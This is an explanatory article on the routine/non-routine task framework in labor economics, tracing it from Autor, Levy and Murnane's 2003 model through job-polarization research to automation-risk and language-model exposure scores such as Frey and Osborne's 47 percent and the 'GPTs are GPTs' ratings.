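# The routine/non-routine task framework in debates on AI and jobs

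## The 2003 model: which tasks computers replace

The routine/non-routine task framework is a labor economics account of which kinds of work computers take over from people and which kinds they make more productive. Economists who use it break a job into tasks and ask whether anyone could write down the rules for doing each one. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave the framework its standard form in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). Other researchers later used it to explain the loss of middle-wage jobs, and then to estimate how much of each occupation AI could do. By April 2026, the EconPapers index listed 3,440 citations of the 2003 article.

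Autor and colleagues wanted to explain why industries, firms and factories that adopted computers also employed more college graduates, in the United States and in other rich countries. Economists called this correlation "skill-biased technical change", meaning that new technology raises demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. Critics complained that the phrase only named the correlation, and Autor and colleagues agreed. Nobody had explained what computers do, or what people do with computers, that makes an educated worker more worth hiring.

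Autor (2013) later pointed out in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* that the standard production function gives labor and machinery fixed roles, so it cannot describe a machine taking over something a worker used to do. Separating tasks from skills solved this problem. A skill is a capability that a worker has, a task is a unit of work activity that produces output, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A machine can therefore take over one task in a job without taking over the rest.

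### "Routine" means programmable

Autor and colleagues began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched onto cards. They argued that a modern computer works the same way, executing stored instructions that specify what to do in every contingency. They called a task *routine* if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and *non-routine* if people do not understand the rules well enough to write them as code. Many tasks are non-routine because people are bad at explaining what they do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell," and *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor 2014) put this observation at the center of an argument about AI.

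In the 2003 model, a task is "routine" if it can be reduced to a set of rules. The term can mislead readers because in ordinary speech it means dull or everyday. Driving through city traffic is an everyday task, but it counted as non-routine because nobody in 2003 could reduce what a driver's eyes and hands do to rules. Calculation counted as routine even though it takes years of schooling.

Crossing this distinction with the older one between mental and manual work gives four cells, each with its own prediction:

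| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping: computers replace workers on a large scale | Medical diagnosis: computers make workers much more productive |
| **Manual** | Repetitive assembly: computers replace workers on a large scale | Truck driving: computers do little either way |

The non-routine cognitive cell covers both analytic tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and interactive ones, such as managing or persuading people. Computers help with these tasks by making information easier to find. For example, a lawyer who can search a whole bibliography does better legal research.

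Machines had been replacing repetitive manual labor since the Industrial Revolution. Computers extended this to routine cognitive tasks. Nineteenth-century office technology had created large numbers of clerical jobs because people had to process information by hand, and computers could now do that work too.

The line between the columns is less fixed than it looks in the table. A machine can take over much of a person's work without copying everything the person does, as the cash machine did with bank tellers' work, though it couldn't verify a signature or make conversation. Engineers can also sometimes automate a task that seems to need human eyes and hands by controlling the surroundings, a point Autor and colleagues took from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. One of their examples of routine work was fitting a windshield on an assembly line, where every car arrives in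 the same position.

### The production function

The formal model is short. Output *Q* depends on two inputs, routine and non-routine:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1

*L_R* is human labor in routine tasks, *L_N* is human labor in non-routine tasks, and *C* is computer capital. All three are measured in efficiency units, so a faster worker supplies more units per hour. The exponent β is the share of income that goes to non-routine work.

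The model adds routine labor and computer capital together, so a firm can use either in place of the other. Economists call such inputs perfect substitutes, and this is why people compete with computers for routine work. The model multiplies routine and non-routine input, so a firm needs both, and more of one raises the value of an extra unit of the other.

The only thing that drives change in the model is the price of a unit of computer capital, ρ, which falls over time for reasons outside the model. Since no firm will pay a person more than a computer costs for the same unit of work, the routine wage equals ρ. (Before computers became cheap enough to compete, the routine wage was probably below ρ and firms had no reason to buy them.) The two wages then depend on θ, the ratio of routine input, human and computer together, to non-routine input:

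w_R = ρ = (1−β) · θ^(−β) and w_N = β · θ^(1−β)

If β is 0.5 and ρ, the price of computer capital, starts at 0.50, then θ is 1 and both wages are 0.50. When the price of computer capital halves to 0.25, the routine wage falls to 0.25 with it. Firms buy computers until θ reaches 4, which doubles the non-routine wage to 1.00. A unit of non-routine work then pays four times as much as a unit of routine work.

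These wages are per efficiency unit, so a worker's earnings also depend on how much of each task they can supply. Workers can do either kind of task but differ in how good they are at each. Suppose a worker can supply one unit of routine work or half a unit of non-routine work. Before the price change, she earns 0.50 in routine work and would earn 0.25 in non-routine work. Afterwards, she would earn 0.25 in routine work and 0.50 in non-routine work, so she moves and earns the same as before. A colleague who can supply only 0.3 units of non-routine work also moves, but his earnings drop from 0.50 to 0.30. The gains go to people who were already good at non-routine tasks, whom Autor and colleagues took to be mostly college graduates. The economy uses more routine input than before, but all of the increase comes from computers, and the amount of routine labor shrinks.

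Autor later described the model as "barebones", which seems fair. Perfect substitution is a simplifying assumption, and the argument needs only that computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in non-routine ones. A bigger simplification is that the equation leaves out non-routine manual work, such as that of the janitors and truck drivers in the table. That gap became important once economists noticed job polarization, the growth of employment at both the top and the bottom of the wage scale.

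The price of computing is the same for everybody, so it gives only one national trend to test the model against. Autor and colleagues therefore worked out what the model implies for separate industries. Industries that used the most routine labor before computers arrived should buy the most computer capital as its price falls. The industries that buy the most should then show the largest drop in routine labor and the largest rise in non-routine labor. The same should hold for occupations.

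### Measuring tasks from 1960 to 1998

Because no data set recorded whether a task was programmable, Autor and colleagues used the best available substitute, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (DOT). The US Department of Labor first published the DOT in 1939 to help employment offices place job seekers. The department's examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. The DOT's successor, the O*NET database, was more up to date but did not allow comparisons over time. Autor and colleagues picked one DOT rating to stand in for each type of task and attached the ratings to census and survey data on who worked in which jobs.

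The ratings have no natural unit, so the three economists converted them to ranks, or centiles, in the 1960 distribution, which set the 1960 average at 50. A rise of ten centiles in a task means that the average job moved up ten places in that ranking.

| Type of task | DOT rating that stood in for it | Change 1970–1998, in centiles |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematics required | +6.8 |
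| Non-routine interactive | Direction, control and planning of activities | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
| Non-routine manual | Eye-hand-foot coordination | −4.9 |

The first four rows change in the direction the model implies, and the model makes no prediction about the last row. Both kinds of routine work had been rising in the 1960s, before computers spread.

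A national trend could have many causes, so the comparison of 140 industries is a stricter test. Industries with a larger share of routine work in 1960 tended to have adopted computers more by 1997. On average, an industry whose routine share was 10 percentage points higher than another's ranked about 19 places higher in computer use. The relationship is statistically significant, but the routine share accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries.

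The timing is more persuasive. Industries that computerized faster also cut routine cognitive work faster, and this association grew stronger in each decade from the 1970s to the 1990s. For the 1960s, Autor and colleagues found no significant association for any of the four task types they tested. If the mix of tasks in the computerizing industries had been changing differently all along, an association should have appeared in the 1960s too.

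The shift also occurred among workers with the same schooling, most clearly among high school graduates and people with some college. It therefore can't be fully explained by firms hiring more college graduates, who tend to do non-routine work, for reasons unrelated to computers. The shift occurred within occupations as well. In 1976 the Labor Department's career handbook described secretaries as people who type, take shorthand and deal with callers; by 2000 the entry included training new staff and doing research on the internet. Between the DOT ratings of 1977 and 1991, routine cognitive work fell most in the occupations that took up computers fastest, but routine manual work showed no such pattern within occupations. The results also held for men and women separately, so women's entry into the workforce can't fully explain them, although women's work did change more than men's.

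The figure people most often take from the paper is 60 percent, which the abstract gives as the share of the shift in demand toward college labor between 1970 and 1998 that the model can explain. Autor and colleagues estimated how many college-educated workers an industry or occupation employs for a given mix of tasks, then applied the changes in that mix that computers seemed to have caused. The detailed results support a narrower claim. For 1980 to 1998, counting changes within occupations as well as movement between them, the share is 60 to 90 percent. For the whole period from 1970, counting only movement between occupations, it is 20 to 25 percent. An earlier draft, *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2001), had put it at 30 to 40 percent. The 60 percent figure is therefore best read as the low end of an estimate for the 1980s and 1990s. Autor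 and colleagues called the calculation illustrative. Even for those decades, it treats computer adoption as an outside cause, although firms in the model choose their computers and their mix of tasks together.

### What the DOT measures cannot show

None of the five ratings measures whether anyone knows the rules of a task. Finger dexterity is a reasonable sign of repetitive factory work in a job like attaching hands to watch faces, one of the Labor Department's own examples, but surgeons need it too. The ratings also describe occupations rather than individual workers, so every bookkeeper in a detailed DOT category gets the same scores whatever tasks she does. The DOT's coverage of service jobs was thin, and it omitted some important skills. Evidence of changes within occupations comes entirely from the examiners' 1991 reassessment, and they chose which jobs to revisit partly because they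 expected those jobs to have changed.

Autor and colleagues checked how much their choice of ratings mattered by combining each one with several plausible alternatives. The overall pattern held, but the link between computers and falling routine cognitive work was now significant only in the 1990s, and a link with interactive work appeared in the 1960s, when there should have been none. They conceded that "variable choice does matter". They could also cite a study by Alexandra Spitz, which found the predicted pattern in German data that described workplace tasks in far more detail.

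A decade later Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, rebuilt the series and extended it to 2009. Routine work had kept falling, with the routine cognitive measure down from 42.6 centiles in 2000 to 39.5 in 2009. But non-routine cognitive work had stopped rising, with the analytic measure at 64.2 in 2000 and 63.9 in 2009. This was unexpected under the 2003 model, since computers were still getting cheaper, and Autor and Price left it unexplained.

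### Two floors of a bank

The same three economists also spent 15 months interviewing and observing staff at a large American bank, because statistics on 140 industries cannot show a computer taking a task away from somebody. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) calls it "Cabot Bank". In 1994 the bank began to photograph checks digitally and to run software that read the amounts. Two departments in the same building used the new system.

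Downstairs, clerks called proof machine operators processed ordinary deposits. Each clerk removed the staples, turned the checks to face the same way, keyed in the amounts, and tracked down the error if a deposit did not add up. The software took over keying legible amounts, and by 1999 it could read about 57 percent of the checks. People still did the other tasks, in three specialized jobs. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), the Boston Fed's shorter account of the same case, reports a drop from 67 to 53 workers per million checks.

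Removing staples is probably one of the dullest tasks in banking, but it was non-routine because no program could guide a machine through it. Almost anybody can do it, so it became the worst-paid job in the two departments, at $9.51 an hour, while the best keyers of badly written checks made $13.50. The difficulty of programming the task kept it from being automated but did little to raise its pay.

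The bank also needed fewer keyers for every million checks as the software improved and read more of the handwriting. Reading scrawled checks was one of the 2003 paper's standard examples of a non-routine task, but at this bank the boundary between what computers could and couldn't do was already moving.

Upstairs, another department handled the roughly 3 percent of checks that had a problem, such as an overdraft or a request to stop payment. Each clerk dealt with one kind of problem and spent much of the day searching through boxes for the right piece of paper. Here, by contrast, the managers merged the narrow jobs into broad ones, so that one clerk dealt with every problem on a given customer's account. The number of clerks needed for 65,000 problem checks a day fell from 650 to 530 before the imaging system was running, and to 470 a year after it arrived. Autor and colleagues credited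 the reorganization with about two-thirds of the gain. Average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour (in 1998 dollars), and the department began to recruit college graduates.

Murnane retold the story in an October 2025 interview for *The Work Goes On*, from Princeton University's Industrial Relations Section. He recalled that it was harder to teach the upstairs clerks to understand the whole system than to teach them computer skills, which was why the bank turned to better-educated staff.

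As the model predicts, the computer took over the programmable task on both floors, and the people who lost out were mostly high school graduates. But the same technology led to narrower jobs on one floor and broader jobs on the other, a difference that the model's production function could not have predicted. At least in the short run, managers decided how to combine the remaining tasks into jobs, and therefore who got a raise.

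### "Not (yet)"

Autor and colleagues limited their claims to the computers of the time. They wrote that tasks demanding flexibility, creativity, general problem-solving or complex communication "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization", and that the need for explicit programmed instructions appeared to be a binding constraint "at present". The division between routine and non-routine work rests on that constraint, and they knew that it did not apply to all software. In their bank study, the three economists had noted that most commercial programs follow explicit rules, with exceptions such as the neural networks that some firms used to search for patterns in data. In a footnote to the 2003 paper, they wrote that pattern-recognition software, including neural networks, was under development but had played little part in the computer revolution of the previous decades. Their example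 was speech recognition, which could pick out words and short phrases but could handle only rudimentary conversation.

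## How the model came to explain the loss of middle-wage jobs

Autor, Levy and Murnane sorted tasks by whether a program could do them, but did not examine what the jobs containing those tasks paid. Goos and Manning did so in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (2004). They pointed out that routine jobs such as bookkeeping and craft work require precision and had never been the least skilled. Many of the worst-paid jobs, such as filling shelves, need only the hand-eye coordination that nearly everyone has but machines lacked. If computers replace routine work, employment should therefore shrink in the middle of the wage scale relative to both ends. Skill-biased technical change instead implies that the lowest-paid jobs do worst.

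Goos and Manning matched the DOT ratings to 1983 US wages. They then counted the workers in each third of the wage distribution whose occupations scored above average on each type of task.

| Type of task | Lowest-paid third | Middle third | Highest-paid third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | 17% | 48% | 88% |
| Non-routine interactive | 3% | 14% | 59% |
| Routine cognitive | 37% | 63% | 43% |
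| Routine manual | 28% | 58% | 35% |
| Non-routine manual | 49% | 33% | 31% |

Routine work peaks in the middle, though plenty of it sits elsewhere.

They then ranked about 370 British occupations by their median wage in 1979 and fitted a curve to the growth of each one by 1999:

Δn = β₀ + β₁w + β₂w²

Here Δn is the change in log employment and *w* is the log of the starting wage. Skill-biased technical change implies that Δn rises with *w* across the whole wage range. Goos and Manning estimated β₁ at −4.5 and β₂ at +2.1, which gives a U shape with its lowest point just below the median wage. The number of care assistants rose from about 104,000 to 539,000 and the number of software engineers from 34,000 to 172,000, while the number of grinding machine operators fell from 56,000 to 8,000.

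When Goos and Manning allowed for the spread of wages within each occupation, they found job growth only below the 11th wage percentile and above the 86th, and it was much stronger at the high-wage end of the U. Some non-routine manual jobs also declined, and Britain had 24 percent fewer cleaners in 1999 than in 1979. Coal miners, who earned more than the median, almost disappeared, but that had more to do with pit closures than with whether their tasks could be programmed.

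### Adding the missing tasks

*The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market* (Autor, Katz and Kearney, 2006) ranked US occupations by their workers' average schooling in 1980. In the 1980s, occupations whose workers had more schooling tended to grow faster, and the least skilled jobs declined. In the 1990s, the most skilled jobs again grew fastest, but low-skill jobs grew modestly and middle-skill jobs did worst.

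To explain this, they added the non-routine manual tasks that the 2003 production function had left out:

Y = A^α · R^β · M^γ, with α + β + γ = 1

*A* is abstract work (the paper's term for non-routine cognitive work), *R* is routine work done by people or computers, and *M* is manual work such as driving, cleaning or waiting on tables. Only college-educated workers can do abstract tasks. High school workers choose between routine and manual tasks. These workers are equally good at manual work but differ in how much routine work they can do.

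Suppose manual work pays 0.50 and a worker can supply 0.6 units of routine work. When a unit of computer capital costs 1.00, she earns 0.60 in a routine job. If the price falls to 0.70, she would earn only 0.42 there, so she moves to manual work. Cheaper routine input raises the manual wage by making manual work more valuable, but people leaving routine jobs push it down by competing for that work. Cheaper routine input also makes abstract work more valuable, and the displaced workers can't compete for it because they have no degrees. The wage gap between the top and the middle therefore always widens, while the gap between the middle and the bottom can widen or narrow.

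US wages fitted this account reasonably well. From 1979 to 1987, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles widened by 21 log points, or about 23 percent. From 1987 to 2004, the upper half of the distribution kept spreading out, while the gap between the median and the 10th percentile narrowed by 4 log points. Autor, Katz and Kearney suggested that displaced workers first crowd into manual jobs, but that once computers do all the routine work, no more workers are displaced and cheaper computing raises wages at both ends. Because the model allows low-end wages to rise or fall, they cannot be strong evidence for or against it.

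### Routine task intensity

David Autor and David Dorn used differences between places as a further test in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013). They combined the DOT scores for each occupation into one index, routine task intensity:

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

In an invented example, a forms clerk scores 8 for routine work, 1 for manual and 2 for abstract, so the index is 2.08 − 0 − 0.69 = 1.39. A ward porter scores 2, 4 and 1 on the same measures, which gives 0.69 − 1.39 − 0 = −0.69. The clerk's higher index means that the clerk's job is more exposed to computers.

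Autor and Dorn classified the occupations in the top third of the index as routine-intensive. They measured the share of workers in those occupations in each of 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that roughly share a labor market. Between 1980 and 2005, employers in zones that started with more routine work adopted more computers, and a larger share of less educated workers there moved into service jobs such as cleaning, catering and personal care. These zones also attracted more college graduates, and earnings grew at both ends of their wage distributions. Because a local boom could affect both the starting mix of jobs and what followed, Autor and Dorn also predicted each zone's routine share from its industries in 1950, long before offices used computers.

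A 2014 study by Goos, Manning and Anna Salomons covered 16 Western European countries from 1993 to 2010. Summarizing this research, the Resolution Foundation's *Looking through the hourglass* (2015) calls the routineness of jobs a good explanation for the changing structure of employment. This finding supports the technological account because wage-setting institutions in these countries differed from those in the United States.

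### Letting workers and machines compete for every task

All of these models fix in advance which workers do which tasks. Acemoglu and Autor's *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2010), published as a handbook chapter in 2011, made the assignment an outcome of the model. It placed tasks on a line from 0 to 1, in order of complexity. Low-, middle- and high-skill workers can all do any task, but more skilled workers have a greater advantage in more complex tasks. Firms give each task to whichever workers or machines do it most cheaply. Without machines, low-skill workers do everything up to a point *I_L*, middle-skill workers do the tasks between *I_L* and *I_H*, and high-skill workers do the rest.

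The economy spends the same amount on every task, so each group's share of income equals the length of its segment:

low = I_L, middle = I_H − I_L, high = 1 − I_H

Suppose each group starts with a third of the line, and machines then become cheaper than workers for a stretch of length 0.2 in the middle. If nothing else changed, the middle group's share of income would fall from 0.33 to 0.13. But the group's labor also becomes cheaper, so firms give middle-skill workers some tasks that both other groups used to do, and the middle group recovers part of its loss.

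When machines take over tasks done by middle-skill workers, those workers' wages fall relative to both low-skill and high-skill wages. Whether low-skill wages also fall relative to high-skill wages depends on which group the displaced workers can more easily replace. If they can do simple tasks almost as well as low-skill workers but are much worse than high-skill workers at complex ones, they put most of the pressure on low-skill wages. Unlike the usual model of skill-biased technical change, this one readily allows a new machine to reduce a whole group's wages in absolute terms. It also allows machines to take over tasks outside the middle of the skill range.

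### Did computers cause it?

The strongest challenge came from three economists at Washington think tanks. *Don’t Blame the Robots* (Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt 2013) traced US occupations back to 1959 and found that the share of employment in high-wage occupations rose from 20.9 percent that year to 34.0 percent in 2007. Employment had been shifting from the middle to the top almost continuously since the 1950s, but wages grew quickly across the board until the 1970s and became much more unequal only in the 1980s. The paper argued that such a steady shift was a poor explanation for the later rise in wage inequality.

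Their own figures weaken the point, because growth in the high-wage share nearly tripled, from 1.5 percentage points in the 1960s to 2.8 in the 1970s and 4.1 in the 1980s. The slowdown after 1999, to 1.3 points a decade, is harder to explain by technology, because computers were still getting cheaper. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Job polarization in the 2000s?*, Schmitt took the framework's failure in that decade as evidence that policy was driving inequality.

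Policy explanations are also incomplete. Autor, Katz and Kearney noted that a falling minimum wage should make low-wage workers cheaper to hire, yet low-wage employment shrank in relative terms as the minimum wage fell in the 1980s. They also conceded that outsourcing could reduce middle-wage employment much as computers do.

Counts of occupations also miss changes in what people do at work. In *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017) analyzed the text of 4.2 million newspaper job ads. Words for routine cognitive tasks fell from 1.01 per thousand in the early 1960s to 0.57 in the late 1990s. Changes within occupations accounted for at least as much of the overall decline in routine work as movement between occupations. Changes in tasks also accounted for 23 of the 42 log points by which the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of men's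 earnings grew between 1960 and 2000. The figure dropped to 4 when Atalay and colleagues held each occupation's tasks fixed, as most studies do.

Patents provide more direct evidence on technology. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label job tasks as routine or non-routine, then measured how closely the text of breakthrough patents matched each task. They linked the results to US earnings records starting in the early 1980s. Workers at the 90th percentile of exposure through routine tasks earned about 2.5 percent less over the next five years than similar workers at the median. Employment also fell where patents matched routine tasks and rose where they matched non-routine ones, as the 2003 model implies. But Kogan and colleagues assumed that inventions close to routine tasks save labor. Earnings losses were also about as large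 for high earners as for low earners, so the study is better evidence that technology displaces routine workers than that it reduces middle-wage jobs in particular.

### Jobs polarized more clearly than wages

If employers want more care assistants and fewer machine operators, care assistants' pay should rise relative to machine operators', but in Britain it fell. Goos and Manning called this "something of a problem" for the routine-task account. They tested whether women entering the workforce had held down pay in these jobs and found that this explained little. Weaker unions and minimum wages seemed more promising explanations, but they left this open. The published version, *Lousy and lovely jobs* (Goos and Manning, 2007), attributes to polarization half of the rise in inequality between the 90th percentile and the median, but only a third of the rise between the median and the 10th percentile.

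Autor gave a fuller answer in 2014. He argued that computers do little to make a cleaner more productive, that people don't buy much more cleaning when it gets cheaper, and that almost anyone can take up the work. More jobs at the bottom therefore need not bring higher pay unless labor is scarce. In *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn’t Present in the United States*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, Mishel welcomed this as a change of position and also read Autor as finding no job polarization in the 2000s. Autor's position on wages had changed less than Mishel suggested, since the 2006 model already left open whether low-end pay would rise. But his 2014 argument does mean that the framework explains the growth of low-wage jobs better than it explains their pay. Autor and Neil Thompson later proposed explaining pay by the scarcity of the expertise that a job's remaining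 tasks require.

### Six ways to measure "routine"

Economists also disagree about which jobs are routine. *Measuring Routine and Cognitive Task Indices Using Large Language Models* (Jeong and Lee, 2024) cites a review that found about six measures, some of which predict changes in occupations better than others. One measure uses 96 of the 162 variables in O*NET, so researchers must decide how much weight to give each.

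The 2003 definition of routine tasks never required repetitiveness, which weakens several critics' objection that the standard DOT measures ignore it. Their complaint about the finger dexterity rating is stronger.

The formula for routine task intensity adds one logarithm and subtracts two, so the index depends on the size of the scores as well as their mix. An occupation that scores 2 for routine work and 1 for each of the other two task types has an index of 0.69. Multiplying all three scores by four lowers the index to −0.69, although the proportions are the same.

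Jeong and Lee proposed a seventh measure. They had two language models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, rate 23,825 O*NET task descriptions from 0 (non-routine) to 1 (routine), and averaged the results. The models gave similar scores for resolving customer complaints (0.3 and 0.4) but differed on preparing page layouts for printing (0.7 and 0.4). A bigger problem is that the instructions reserved a score of 1 for tasks that current technology can fully automate. The measure therefore changes whenever the technology does, and it comes close to assuming what the framework is supposed to explain. Jeong and Lee advise against using it for the years before 2000.

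### From two growing ends to one

The 2013 update by Autor and Price initially seemed to strengthen the case for polarization. Routine work continued to fall, while non-routine manual work stopped its long decline, rising from 42.5 centiles in 2000 to 43.8 in 2006. By 2009 it had slipped to 43.1, only slightly above its 2000 level. Routine cognitive work fell much more steeply for women (from 56.6 centiles in 1980 to 36.9 in 2009) than for men (from 46.9 to 40.3). Many women moved up from routine office jobs, as shown by the rise in their analytic task measure from 50.0 to 61.9.

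The share of low-paid jobs has since fallen. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) divided US occupations into low-, middle- and high-paid groups. They found strong polarization from 2000 to 2010 and weaker polarization from 2010 to 2016. Between 2016 and 2022, low- and middle-paid jobs each lost about 2 percentage points of employment, while high-paid jobs gained slightly more than 4. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market* (2025), Deming called this an "upward ramp", unlike the "downward ramp" that had worried people in the 2000s, when low-paid jobs were growing and better-paid ones were not. That description of the 2000s is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding of large gains at both ends, and the discrepancy suggests that the shape depends heavily on where researchers draw the lines between groups.

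The pandemic accounts for some of the recent change, since food service and personal care jobs collapsed in 2020 and had only partly recovered by 2024. But low-paid service employment had already stopped growing in the early 2010s. Deming and colleagues attribute this mainly to rising wages for low-paid workers and a tighter labor market, with automation at most an indirect cause. The continued loss of middle-paid jobs fits the routine-task account, but growth in low-paid service jobs seems to have depended on a supply of cheap labor as well as on machines being unable to do the work.

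Retail sales had one of the largest declines in employment, with 850,000 fewer workers in 2023 than in 2013. Deming and colleagues think online retail is probably the reason, and they note that companies such as Amazon use AI to recommend products, personalize prices and manage stock. These systems infer patterns from data, so nobody has to write down the rules a good salesperson follows.

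## From routine tasks to scores of automation risk and AI exposure

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) based a forecast on the abilities of software that learns from examples. Computers had already begun to do two of the tasks that the 2003 paper had called non-routine. Software could read many kinds of handwriting, and Google had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

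Engineers could now use data instead of explicit rules. For example, human experts translate United Nations documents into six languages, so Google could judge a translation program by how closely it reproduced their work, without anyone having to explain what makes a translation good. Frey and Osborne argued that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task this way unless it ran into one of three "engineering bottlenecks".

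### Three bottlenecks and 70 labels

Frey and Osborne kept the 2003 production function but changed how it divides labor into two kinds. In their version, computers can substitute for labor in any task outside the engineering bottlenecks, even if no one can state the rules for doing it.

Perception and manipulation was a bottleneck because robots struggled to identify objects in cluttered places such as homes, handle irregular objects, and recover after dropping one. Creative intelligence was another because programmers could not say clearly enough what makes a new idea valuable, although a program could easily produce something new. Social intelligence, which people need for negotiation, persuasion and care, was a third because it depends on common sense that people find hard to put into words. Polanyi's paradox therefore still limited automation, but for much less work than in the 2003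 model.

To turn the bottlenecks into scores, Frey and Osborne met with machine learning researchers and went through the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations. They gave an occupation a 1 if the latest equipment, with enough data, could do every task in it, and a 0 otherwise. They labeled only the occupations they were most confident about.

They then chose nine O\*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks:

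- for perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces
- for creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of fine arts
- for social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

A statistical method called a Gaussian process classifier learned from the 70 examples how the nine variables related to the labels. It estimated an "automatability" value, *f*, for each occupation and converted it to a probability:

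P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Frey and Osborne applied the classifier to all 702 occupations for which they had data, including the 70 they had labeled, so an occupation's probability could contradict its label if the label didn't fit the pattern.

To check the method, they trained the classifier on a random half of the labeled occupations and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation labeled 1 and one labeled 0, the classifier ranked the pair correctly about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent with the nine variables, but not that the labels were right, since the predictions were compared only with the researchers' own labels.

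### What the 47 percent means

Frey and Osborne found that 47 percent of US employment was in high-risk occupations, which they defined as those with a probability of automation above 0.7. Another 19 percent was in medium-risk occupations, between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 percent was in low-risk ones. The 702 occupations they studied had about 138 million workers in 2010, so the high-risk group contained roughly 65 million jobs.

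Frey and Osborne's 47 percent is the share of workers whose whole occupation could probably be automated, judging by the technology alone. It is not a forecast of how many jobs will disappear. They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and did not count new jobs that might appear. The only timeframe they gave was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

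But they invited the stronger reading by describing the probabilities as a rough timeline and saying they expected computers to replace most workers in transport, office support and production.

The forecast also differed from the pattern of job polarization. The probability of automation fell steeply as wages and education rose, so Frey and Osborne expected machines to replace mainly low-paid workers. These included many in service jobs, which had been growing because computers could not do them. Frey and Osborne rated paralegals at high risk and the lawyers they assist at low risk.

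### Same job title, different tasks

In *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* (2016), the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that this method treats everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. For example, machines might be able to do everything that six out of ten clerks do, while the other four also deal with difficult customers. Scoring the occupation as a whole could count all ten jobs as at risk.

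Arntz and colleagues used survey data on individual workers' tasks to estimate that 9 percent of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries. The OECD later made its own job-level estimate, which put 14 percent of jobs at high risk on average and 10 percent in the United States. Much of Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate for the United States therefore seems to come from assuming that workers in the same occupation do the same tasks.

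A decade after their forecast, Frey and Osborne argued in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* that counting the tasks machines can do is misleading in a different way. Lamplighters disappeared because engineers learned to control electric streetlights from a substation, not because anyone built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. A task-by-task assessment would have found the lamplighter's job safe. Job-level estimates are probably the better guide to what a machine can do in a job as employers organize it today, but they can miss the effects of redesigning the work.

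In the same reappraisal, Frey and Osborne conceded that two of their bottlenecks had weakened. Language models could now handle many online social tasks and do creative work that recombines existing ideas. They wrote that AI can potentially do any task that people can do remotely. They still expected people to keep work that depends on meeting in person, conceptual leaps, or physical skill where mistakes are dangerous.

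They compared generative AI's likely near-term effects to those of Uber, which let drivers who knew little about a city compete with its taxi drivers. Hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent when Uber arrived, but jobs did not disappear.

Frey and Osborne also doubted that larger models alone would extend automation much further, but technology has since passed some of the limits they described. *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), reviews progress on all three bottlenecks. In one study it cites, language models scored 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 percent for people. The humanoid robot Atlas can recover when it drops an object, a problem Frey and Osborne listed as unsolved in 2013.

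### Scoring tasks for language models

Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock rated individual work activities in O\*NET on a five-point scale for how suitable they were for machine learning, then averaged the scores for each occupation. The averages ranged only from about 2.6 to 3.6, because most jobs mix suitable and unsuitable tasks.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, adapted this approach to large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They took 19,265 tasks and 2,087 more general work activities from O\*NET. For each one, they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. There were three possible ratings:

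- **E0:** the model cannot do this.
- **E1:** the model can do this on its own, through a simple interface such as ChatGPT.
- **E2:** the model cannot do this on its own, but it could with additional software built on top of it.

They calculated three scores for each occupation from these ratings. The lowest, α, counts only E1 tasks. The middle one, β, also counts E2 tasks at half weight, since somebody still has to build the software. (This β is unrelated to the exponent β in the 2003 production function.) The highest, ζ, counts E1 and E2 tasks equally.

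Take an invented job with ten equally important tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0:

α = 3/10 = 0.3

β = (3 + 0.5 × 4)/10 = 0.5

ζ = (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7

Some of the ratings came from Eloundou and colleagues and some from annotators who had already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. An early version of GPT-4 also rated every task. The people and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure (E1) 81 percent of the time, but each marked about 15 percent of tasks as E1, and two raters who did that at random would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22, though it rose to 0.65 when E1 and E2 were counted together.

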